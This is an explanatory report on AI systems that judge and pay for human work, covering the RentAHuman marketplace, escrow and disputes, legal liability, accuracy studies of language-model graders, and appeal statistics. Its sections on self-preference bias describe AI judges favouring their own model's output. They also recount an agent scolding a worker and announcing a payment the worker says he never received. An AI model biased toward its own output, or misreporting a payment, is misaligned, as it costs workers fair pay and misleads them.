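# Disputes and Appeals When AI Systems Judge Human Work

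## How an AI comes to accept, reject and pay for human work

AI systems check much of the work people do. They grade essays, watch students during exams, look for rule-breaking in posts and videos, and compare a freelancer's files with the client's order. An AI judge is an AI system that accepts, rejects, scores or flags a person's work. It makes a false rejection when it turns away good work or flags an honest person, and a false acceptance when it lets bad work through or misses rule-breaking. A false rejection may lower a student's grade, while a paid worker loses the fee. In some markets, the client who withholds that fee also acts through an AI.

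RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, shows the whole sequence. Customers can connect an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages or spending money, and the agent can then hire people for in-person jobs like inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. Y Combinator's page *RentAHuman* lists a team of three and describes "live deployments" that include an AI-managed laundromat.

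### One task from order to payment

RentAHuman's website describes the process in four steps: prompt, match, proof and payment. The documentation supplied with its agent software gives an example in which an agent offers one particular person $200 to photograph a line of products by 1 April 2026. The order requires ten pictures of each product on a white background, as PNG files of at least 3000 by 3000 pixels. These are the acceptance criteria, the conditions set before the work starts that a submission must meet. A short program could check the pixel count and file type, but two honest people might disagree about whether a background is white enough.

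The payer is the party that owes money for the work, whether or not an AI agent acts for it. A payer with a standard account puts the $200 into escrow, where a third party holds it until the payer accepts the work or somebody decides the dispute. Payers with enterprise accounts may instead pay after they confirm completion.

Next, the worker submits the job for judging. In the photography job, the worker submits the files that were ordered, so the judge can examine the work itself. For most errands, nobody on the paying side sees the job done, and the judge has to infer what happened from a photograph, a receipt or a location record. A worker can therefore deliver a package properly and still fail because the photograph is blurred or leaves out the street number. If the rejection notice reads only "task not completed", the worker can't tell whether the problem was the delivery or the evidence.

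The payer then compares the submission with the criteria and, if they approve it, the worker is paid. Under a rule called automatic release, the worker is also paid if the payer does nothing. In the example, the $200 would go out on 3 April, two days after the deadline. The payer can stop the payment by objecting in time. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, an explainer from March 2026, instead describes proof that triggers "an automatic payout", which suggests that the photograph itself releases the money.

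The agent objects by opening a dispute, which freezes the escrow, and an administrator at RentAHuman reviews the case. The sample complaint in the documentation gives the category "poor quality" and the reasons that the photographs measured 800 by 800 pixels and had distracting backgrounds. It is a fairly good complaint because it includes the facts and the criterion they breach, which is most of what a statement of reasons needs. A statement of reasons is a notice to the affected person of what was decided, on which facts and under which rule. A worker who received this complaint could answer the charge about size by checking the dimensions of the files. The administrator's reconsideration counts as human review if a person with the authority, time and information to change the decision carries it out.

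Other designs follow much the same order. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should hand work to others, verification releases payment, updates the worker's reputation and assigns liability. Under such a scheme, a worker whose work is wrongly rejected loses the fee and carries a record of failure to the next job. The IETF's *VCAP* (2026), an early draft with no standing as an internet standard, sets out escrow, proof, verification, release and human review for agents that hire other agents. According to the draft, a shared protocol is needed because every marketplace currently invents its own system. Workers therefore cannot assume that RentAHuman's deadlines and defaults apply elsewhere.

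### What the AI checks, and how much it decides

The photography job needs an acceptance tester, a judge that decides, yes or no, whether a single submission meets the criteria. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated tasks, describes checks done by programs, people or AI models using rules, rubrics or checklists. For example, the programming benchmark SWE-bench runs tests on the altered code, while PresentBench has a model go through a checklist. Both benchmarks measure the work of AI systems, but their methods apply just as well to a person's work. In a dispute, anyone can rerun a test and get the same result, but a model's opinion that a background is distracting is harder to reproduce or refute.

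A grader gives a score instead of a yes or no. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off below which work goes unpaid, so a worker may dispute the score, the cut-off or both. An auditor looks for breaches of the rules, often in a person's conduct or records and sometimes long after the work was accepted. Software that flags a student for looking away from the screen is an auditor, and so is software that flags an essay as machine-written. The person flagged has to answer an accusation about how they did the work, and the quality of the work may be no defence. One product can fill more than one of these roles, such as a system that scores an essay and also reports on its authorship.

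The judge's power is a separate matter from its role. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, place the authority that people delegate to AI on a scale that runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes something in the world. For paid work the scale yields three arrangements:

- the AI advises a person, who decides;
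- the AI decides for the payer, and a person or another system handles the money;
- the AI decides and releases the money itself.

The deployer, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and answers for it in law, can sometimes change the system's role in hiring and paying people by changing a setting. Sazabi's documentation page *RentAHuman* describes a connector that lets Sazabi's agent post tasks on the marketplace, fund escrow and release payment. The customer, who is the deployer here, can make the connection read-only or switch individual tools on and off. The task listing need not change when the deployer changes these settings.

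An AI's apparent decision may also depend on what people tell it. In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, to release a lobster into the sea. The agent publicly scolded him for sending photographs when they had discussed video. Its anonymous handlers then told Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…*, that the agent could not see photographs or video. They looked at the material and described it to the agent, which reacted to their description. The agent announced that $270 had left escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days and received nothing. The handlers said that they had sent the payment and that the platform might be at fault. Wilkins could not establish which account was right. An appeal would have to determine whether the fault lay in the handlers' description,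 the agent's reaction or the payment transfer, of which the worker could observe only the transfer.

### What the listings show

Two studies have counted what is offered on RentAHuman, and both suggest caution about the idea of a large market in which machines employ people.

For the earlier one, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February 2026. An identifier on each listing shows how it reached the site. Of the 303, 204 came through a web browser, which a person or a program could have been operating. Another 52 came through an API key, a credential that lets software use the site directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Together, these two software channels account for 99 listings, or 32.7%. That isn't necessarily the share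 posted by AI employers, since a person can write a script that uses an API key. Some accounts do look automated, however. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds.

Several of these listings had workers send their results directly to a program. One pipeline's task was to phone an organisation, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of these were "localhost" addresses, which point to whichever computer opens them. A worker who followed the instructions exactly would have sent the answer to their own machine, and the payer's software would have recorded no submission.

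The later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. It excluded advertisements, offers of service and posts that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779. Two coders independently marked each listing for 13 requirements, and a third settled their disagreements. Written confirmation was the most common requirement, at 57.8%. Photo proof appeared in 37.1% of the listings, identity proof in 30.9% and video in 26.6%, while 19.4% required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. The coding does not separate proof from the task itself (a photograph may be the whole job), so the figures overstate what workers supply only as proof. Even so, payment for the task may not make up for disclosing identity information, and a worker whose submission is rejected has disclosed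 it without earning the fee.

Of the 779 listings, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 by "other". The 72 agent-or-bot listings came from 20 displayed names. The labels deserve little trust in either direction. In February the site had marked 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that arrived through software channels. YeckehZaare found that 75.0% of the agent-or-bot listings asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of the human ones. But he chose that comparison after seeing the data, and 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork, which sends people outdoors regardless of who posts it. He treats the gap as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right.

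Neither study can provide a rejection rate, because listings do not show what workers submitted or how payers judged it. The February data suggest that many tasks never reach that stage, since 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar read this as evidence that payers systematically take the work and disappear, though the listings would look the same if payers had lost interest and closed them. Their stronger evidence is a single trial in which one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot, and received neither a reply nor payment. Escrow offers no protection at that stage, because the payer has not yet hired anyone. RentAHuman's software also has a mode in which people upload photographs, videos or documents instead of applying, so the payer has the files before choosing whom to accept.

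RentAHuman's headline numbers measure registrations and places for workers, not completed jobs. Its homepage advertised more than 787,000 registered profiles in early December 2026. In February it advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places across its 303 listings; a single listing can seek 500 people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 "job ads" that month, probably also a count of places. Few of the places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give a fill rate of 0.8% in one table, but the 295 filled places they mention elsewhere would make it 2.4%. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

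### Who owes the money

An unpaid worker cannot sue the AI agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing English law deals with damage that AI causes without anyone intending it. According to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable in its own right. The statement does not bind courts and concerns harm more than unpaid fees, but the point about personality also applies to contracts, because something that is not a legal person cannot owe a debt.

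Somebody else must then be the party to the contract. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary of July 2026, lists three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The account owner seems the natural choice if it gave the agent the task and the budget, because that makes it the deployer. The developer may have sold a general tool and know nothing about the job. The platform's duties depend on what it promised, and a claim that it mishandled the escrow is separate from a claim against the payer for payment.

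Courts have been reluctant to let deployers blame their AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. The supplier of an AI judge may therefore be sued alongside the company that uses it. Neither case concerned a worker's fee, and the *Mobley* ruling did not decide the claim.

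In both cases, however, the claimant knew which company to name. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They call this the legal attribution gap. They propose a registry of agents to close it, so they have an interest in the gap being large, but RentAHuman's documentation supports their argument on this point. An agent can register itself with a name and an email address, without a human operator. It receives a cryptographic identity that nobody else can imitate, which proves that the same key is in use as before but does not reveal who holds it. An agent can also keep several identities and delete them. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account posting as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

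Until the worker knows who the deployer is, they have nobody to send a claim to and cannot tell which country's law governs it. They also cannot get the evidence, because the deployer holds the agent's instructions and whatever people told the agent about the submission. Payment records may be the best lead. Standard accounts fund their escrow through the payment company Stripe, and the JURIST commentator found that the marketplace settles through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a payment record probably connects even a self-registered agent to a cardholder. The platform or its payment processor holds that record, so a worker who has only a display name will usually have to start by asking one of them whose account it was.

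## How well AI systems judge work, and where they err

An AI judge of essays, code or files is now usually a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads the work and the marking instructions, then writes a verdict. Studies have found that these verdicts match those of human graders anywhere from about a third of the time to nearly always. Agreement seems to depend largely on how precisely good work is defined.

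### From submission to verdict

The process starts with a prompt, the text that the deployer's software sends to the model. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a grader for a university course in which students write proofs. Its prompt contained the problem, the instructor's solution, the student's answer and a rubric (a list of marking criteria). For the $200 photography job on RentAHuman, the prompt would contain the order, the acceptance criteria and the image files.

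Next, the model answers yes or no to each criterion in the rubric, either one per prompt or all at once. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) distinguish this from two other methods, in which the model gives the whole submission one score or picks the better of two submissions.

Software then turns the answers into a total. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of AI answers to questions about pancreatic cancer, uses a typical formula. It adds the points for criteria met, subtracts any penalties, divides by the maximum and multiplies by 100. Suppose the photography rubric gives four points for ten pictures of each product, three for white backgrounds, two for image size and one for the file type. A photographer who meets every criterion except the white backgrounds scores 70.

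A score of 70 earns the photographer $200 if the pass mark is 70 and nothing if it is 75, so the fee depends on one opinion about whether a background is white. Pass marks for paid work can be very high. The research group Epoch AI marked AI systems on its routine work against the standard it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The highest-scoring systems met 65% of the rubric, which Epoch counted as failure because it would have rejected or sent back the same work from a person. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

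### Measuring a judge against experts

When a program can establish the right answer, an AI judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match that answer. Most paid work has no such answer, so researchers ask experts to mark the same submissions and count how often the AI agrees with them. For a yes-or-no criterion, they pair each expert verdict with each AI verdict on the same submission and report the share of pairs that match.

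The rate of agreement with experts can make a poor judge look good. If 90% of submissions deserve to pass, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned their usual proportions of passes and fails at random. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero.

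A reader also needs to know how often the experts agree with each other. Without the AI, a payer would have to rely on an expert, and a second expert might have decided differently. An AI that agrees with experts on 66% of cases is only slightly worse than another expert if two experts agree on 71%, but much worse if they agree on 99%.

An AI judge can exceed the level of agreement between experts, which researchers often call a ceiling. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) used scripts from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16, each marked by two examiners. On English essays, the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other. This can happen because both examiners' errors contribute to the gap between them. If each examiner independently strays from the fair mark by about three marks, the typical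 gap between them is about 4.2 (the square root of 9 + 9), while a judge that always gave the fair mark would typically be three marks away from either. The English results rest on only eight questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Agreement rates also combine two kinds of error. A judge that disagrees with experts on 4% of criteria may be failing good work, passing bad work, or both, and the difference matters to workers.

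### Results for professional work, essays and code

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabelled pieces of work, then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They scored agreement between grader and expert as 1 for a match, 0.5 when only one of them called a tie, and 0 for opposite choices. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the figures in the table are closer to what guessing would achieve than they seem.

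Two studies used rubrics instead. *MKA* (2026) checked professional tasks against pass-or-fail criteria, with three human raters for comparison. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had experts write rubrics and assign scores for business questions before seeing the AI's.

| Source | What the judge decided | AI–human agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
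| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Whether work meets one criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | A score, to within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Which rubric item fits part of a proof | 63–67% | 87% |

The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The AI figure rises 30 points in a year between the first two rows, but the human figure rises by almost as much, which suggests that the question got easier. People disagree far more about which of two reports is better than about whether a report contains a particular item. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from exam questions, essays and scientific plots in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics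 assessment formats*. They argue that an AI's marks are valid to the extent that the marking criteria can be made explicit.

Small error rates on individual criteria add up. If a worker must meet all 20 of a job's criteria and an AI judge agrees with a human on each one 96.2% of the time, the chance that all 20 verdicts match the human's is about 46%, compared with 96% for a second human. This assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but 96% agreement on individual criteria still doesn't mean that 96 in 100 payment decisions will be correct.

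In the business study, experts called 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, although only 40% of the AI's scores came within ten points of their own. People evidently endorse marks they would not have given. A reviewer who only has to say whether the AI's mark is acceptable will therefore probably uphold more marks than one who grades the work afresh.

An AI can also write the rubric, as a payer's agent might. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a model each wrote rubrics for ranking AI-written medical notes. At first, the clinicians' rankings agreed with each other (a median correlation of 0.47 to 0.57) more than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). In later rounds, the model's rankings agreed with the clinicians' (0.42 to 0.46) at least as much as the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). The model's rubrics had improved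 a little, but much of the gap closed because the clinicians agreed less with each other.

AI did worse in the largest recent test of university marking than on the GCSE scripts. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) covered 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to the University of Cambridge. British degrees have five bands, from First to Fail. Durham University's *Using AI for marking* reports that the AI chose the same band as the human marker for about 63% of Cambridge essays, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Band agreement is a strict test, since marks of 69 and 70 fall in different bands. But no model or prompt worked best at all three universities, so a good result at one was a poor guide to results at another. A marketplace that has tested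 its AI judge on product photographs should not assume it will judge translations as well.

All three models also squeezed marks towards the middle, marking the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports the same pattern for 50 bioscience essays marked by ChatGPT, with one AI mark 40 points away from the human one. In paid work, this would let weak work through if the pass mark were low, and fail some of the best work if it were high.

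Some models also mark more harshly than others. On the GCSE essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B gave the lowest marks, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave marks closest to the examiners'. A deployer who replaces one model with another may therefore change who gets paid, even if the criteria stay the same.

**Code and research papers.** A model's judgment of code can be checked by running tests. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether given programs met each of 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems. Accuracy ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, to 97% for GPT-5. A payer with tests could run them directly, and would need a model's opinion only on matters the tests don't cover, such as whether another programmer could follow the code.

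The evidence on how AI systems judge research papers covers their criticism more than their verdicts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts. An AI judge also preferred them, but that is weaker evidence, for reasons the next experiments show. A reviewer can also write a useful review and still be wrong about whether to accept the paper. Similarly, in Mahinpei and colleagues' proof course, teaching assistants often disputed the model's grades, but where every grader had left comments, they ranked the model's comments first more often than anyone else's.

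### Preference for the model's own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model more than the output deserves. A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments confused such correct judgements with self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem by looking only at cases where a program confirmed that an output had failed a criterion. They counted how often each judge wrongly marked these failures as passes, then divided the rate for the judge's own output by its average rate for the output of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, so its ratio compares two small numbers, but its mistakes heavily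 favored its own output. On simpler checks, such as whether a text contains commas, nearly all of the 12 judges favored their own output, but the result was statistically significant for only two.

Removing names from the work may not stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the effect. A study of 20 models described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) suggests that greater ability does not remove the bias either. One likely cause is familiarity with the style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that training a model to recognise its own text better or worse changed how much it preferred that text.

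Most of these experiments compare one AI's output with another's, but the worker in a payment dispute is a person. GDPval is closer to that situation because its grader compared AI work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when the AI work came from capable OpenAI models. They link this to self-preference, though the experts also agreed less with one another about the work of capable models, which is harder to tell from a professional's. Any such preference could put a worker at a disadvantage if the judge compares the submission with a draft of its own, or if the worker wrote unaided and a rival used the same model as the judge.

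### Order, length and repeated runs

When a model compares two submissions, the order in which it reads them may affect which one it picks. Pombal and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and recorded a tie if the winner changed. Marking each submission separately against a rubric avoids this problem.

A bias towards length is harder to assess, because a longer essay may well be a better one. Models don't always reward length more than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared scores with length in three collections of essays. In the first, the human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the model's correlation was lower. In the second, the two hardly differed, and in the third the model's correlation was higher, at 0.33 against 0.18. But the Chinese science reporter 张 (2026) recounts in *AI与人*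 that all three models that marked the 761 psychology assignments tended to give higher marks for longer essays, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. People who know or guess how a judge works can write submissions to sway it.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a pass in one run and a fail in the next. The variation is now fairly small, at least with clear criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria. They disagreed on about one in 36, and one such criterion could decide whether a worker just below the pass mark gets paid.

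AI judges can be consistent without being accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer rubric wording improves AI judges, and found that it made them agree more with one another but no more with humans. So a worker who receives the same rejection three times still doesn't know whether it is right.

### Unusual work and evidence out of reach

The proof course shows how correct work can lose marks for being different. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded the same 30 submissions to one problem in five linked parts. On the first part, all three graders agreed almost perfectly. On the last part, the two assistants agreed with each other on the quality of the solution 93% of the time, but with the model only 33% of the time.

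The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when a proof took a different route from the instructor's solution. The study covers one course and a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer models may still make the same kind of error, because when a payer puts one example of good work in the prompt, the judge may treat departures from it as faults, even when a photographer has found a better angle.

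AI judges cannot examine some evidence properly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public GDPval tasks as ungradable by its automated grader. The grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, displayed some fonts wrongly and struggled with sounds other than speech, so a good file could look broken to it. OpenAI could leave those tasks out of its results, but a payer's judge has to return a verdict on every job. Unless the deployer lets it answer "cannot tell", it may reject good work because of a missing font.

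Physical errands are harder to judge. A model can check whether a photograph shows a parcel on a doorstep, but not, from the photograph alone, whose doorstep it is or whether the parcel stayed there. For a site visit, the judge may have only the worker's written account. Exam-proctoring software has a related difficulty, since it infers cheating from a camera's view. GDPval excludes manual and physical work, so its agreement figures are weak evidence of how well AI systems judge the storefront inspections and deliveries that agents order on RentAHuman.

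### The case for AI judges

Human graders have most of these faults too. In the business study, more than half of the paired expert scores differed by over ten points. When the teaching assistants disagreed about a proof, often one of them had missed an error. In one essay collection, human markers' scores rose more steeply with length than AI judges' scores did. Human grading is also slow. Each expert comparison in GDPval took more than an hour on average. An hour of expert time is too expensive for checking a $15 errand, so the alternative to an AI judge may be a quick look by the client.

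Another advantage of an AI judge is that its deployer can experiment on it. The deployer can run it on several hundred old submissions that experts have already marked, count the false rejections and false acceptances separately, and correct the model if it is uniformly harsh. The deployer can also add irrelevant paragraphs to a report to see whether the score rises, or have the judge mark the same essay several times to see whether the score changes. Repeated marking would not work as a test of a human examiner, who would remember the essay.

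Researchers have used such tests to improve AI judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different companies reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it, and kept or raised accuracy. In *iRULER* (2026), a grader that worked from an explicit rubric had an agreement score of 0.88 with two writing tutors, compared with 0.76 for a version without that structure. The tutors scored 0.96 with each other on a slightly different measure.

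Some organisations that know these systems best still leave the final judgement to people. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts over their own automated grader. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators judge every submission on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The evaluators' decision is close to the one a payer makes about a freelancer's files.

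The tests also require access to the judge, its prompt and work that experts have marked. A deployer can get all of these, but a worker generally has only one submission and one verdict. The worker can resubmit the same file to see whether the verdict changes, if the marketplace allows it. They would need other people's results to show that the judge marks a whole kind of work too harshly.

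## Who bears the cost of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

When an AI judge accepts bad work, the payer loses the fee and may have to pay someone else to redo the job. When it rejects good work, the worker loses the fee and may also lose later jobs, while the payer loses work that was worth more than its price.

### What a rejection costs the worker

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a worker whose submission is wrongly rejected can lose both the payment and access to better-paid tasks. Clients approve or reject each submission, and according to *Boomerang* (2019), they can refuse payment without the worker being able to contest it. *Out the Window* (2019), a project that collected videos through the site, reports that many better-paid tasks are open only to workers with a high approval rate, often 95, 98 or 99%. Workers who fall below the required rate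 have to do low-paid tasks until they reach it again, and when that rate is 99%, it takes 99 approvals to offset one rejection.

Rejections are rare on average. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) counted 6,306 rejections among about a million judged tasks, or 0.6%. This may be partly because workers return tasks they fear failing, giving up any pay to protect their record. Some clients reject far more than others. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), workers had recorded rejections from only 10 of 72 clients, but four of those ten rejected more than a quarter of the work. These figures predate today's AI judges, so they are better evidence of how a rejection can affect a worker than of how often rejections happen now.

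The client's instructions may also be at fault. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) reports that some workers misunderstood a validation task, probably because the instructions called it "practice". The researchers let workers who contacted them complete the task and have the rejection reversed. One worker, who had no other income, told them "I can't afford a rejection".

### How sure the judge should be

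The two losses determine how sure a judge ought to be before it accepts. Let p be the probability that a submission is good, A the loss from accepting bad work and R the loss from rejecting good work. Accepting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting carries one of p × R. Accepting is at least as good a choice when (1 − p) × A ≤ p × R, which rearranges to:

p ≥ A / (A + R)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule, which also covers decisions about loans and credit card fraud.

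Suppose a job pays $100 and good work is worth $125 to the payer. If the payer accepts worthless work, it loses $100, so A = 100. If it rejects good work, the worker loses $100 and the payer loses the $25 of value above the price, so R = 125. The threshold is 100/225, or 0.44, so the judge should accept some submissions that are slightly more likely to be bad than good. If the payer counted only its own losses, its threshold would be 100/125, or 0.80.

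Elkan warns that people easily measure different losses from different baselines. Someone might add the worker's lost $100 to the full $125 and get $225, forgetting that the payer kept its $100. The figure for A also depends on a moral choice. It leaves out the $100 a worker gains when paid for bad work, because the worker did not earn it. If that gain counted, the fee would just move from one person to another, so A would be zero and the judge should accept everything.

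The threshold depends on the cost of each error. If a wrong rejection also costs the worker $75 in later jobs, R rises to $200 and the threshold falls to 0.33. If instead a bad translation would cost the payer $1,000 in all, the threshold rises to 0.89.

The judge also has to estimate p correctly, which depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that are bad. Suppose a deployer tuned the judge on examples, half of which were bad, and the judge now gives a photograph a 30% chance of being good. If only 10% of the submissions on the marketplace are bad, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate raises that chance to 79%. The correction assumes that good work on the marketplace looks like the good work in the tuning examples, and likewise for bad work.

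### A thousand submissions

Suppose workers send in 1,000 submissions, of which 900 are good. The judge rejects 5% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Workers appeal 40% of the rejections of good work and 10% of the rejections of bad work. The reviewer who hears the appeals makes no mistakes.

| | Good work | Bad work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted by the judge | 855 | 20 | 875 |
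| Rejected by the judge | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Appealed | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Overturned | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Still rejected | 27 | 80 | 107 |

The judge is wrong about 65 submissions, or 6.5% of the total, but 36% of its rejections are wrong. The reviewer reverses 18 of the 26 appealed decisions, an overturn rate of 69%. Even with a perfect reviewer, 27 good submissions stay unpaid.

The judge's rejections are defensible as a group because 36% is below the 44% threshold. They are no longer defensible if each wrong rejection also costs the worker $75 in later jobs. The judge's mistakes would then cost $11,000 before any appeals, while accepting all 1,000 submissions unread would cost $10,000, at least until workers noticed and stopped trying.

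The overturn rate equals the share of rejections that are wrong only if the reviewer is always right and workers with good work and bad work appeal at the same rate. If 40% of the workers with bad work appealed too, the reviewer would hear 50 appeals and overturn the same 18 rejections, a rate of 36%.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that the judge is accurate. If the appeal form were so awkward that only a tenth as many people used it, the reviewer would hear two or three appeals instead of 26, but the judge would be no more accurate. An outsider also can't work out the number of wrong rejections from the totals. If 18 of 26 appeals succeed and 99 rejected workers never appeal, anywhere from 18 to 117 of the 125 rejections could be wrong. Narrowing that range requires examining cases that nobody appealed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests estimating error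 rates by reviewing a set of cases more intensively, and a random audit would do this.

Workers' appeals provide no information about the 20 bad submissions that the judge accepted, because workers who were paid have no reason to appeal. A deployer that learned only from appeals would see 18 cases in which the judge was too strict and none in which it was too lenient. If the deployer then loosened the judge until it rejected 4% of good work and 50% of bad work, successful appeals would fall from 18 to about 14. That would look like progress, but the total loss before appeals would rise from $7,625 to $9,500. Appeals in American criminal courts are similarly one-sided, because prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014, *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*).

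### Overturn rates in practice

American health insurance is one of the few areas where an overturn rate can be compared with an audit. Medicare Advantage plans are taxpayer-funded private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and that insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials.

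The US health department's inspector general audited a random sample of 250 denials from one week of that year. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures cover slightly different decisions, and an appeal can succeed because the doctor sends a missing document. Still, anyone who mistook the overturn rate for the share of wrong denials would have overstated that share about sixfold.

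A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth makes that mistake. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict, an AI model that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital, has a "90% error rate", on the basis that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. By the same reasoning, the judge in the table would have an error rate of 69%. The complaint also states that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a different insurance market. According to KFF, 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed in 2024.

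The model may still be inaccurate even though the statistic is bad. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for nursing-facility care in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so at least 17% of all denials were overturned. Appeals of denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, succeeded 97% of the time. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has withstood a serious challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal records. Those records might allow a better estimate of the model's accuracy, especially if they cover patients who never appealed.

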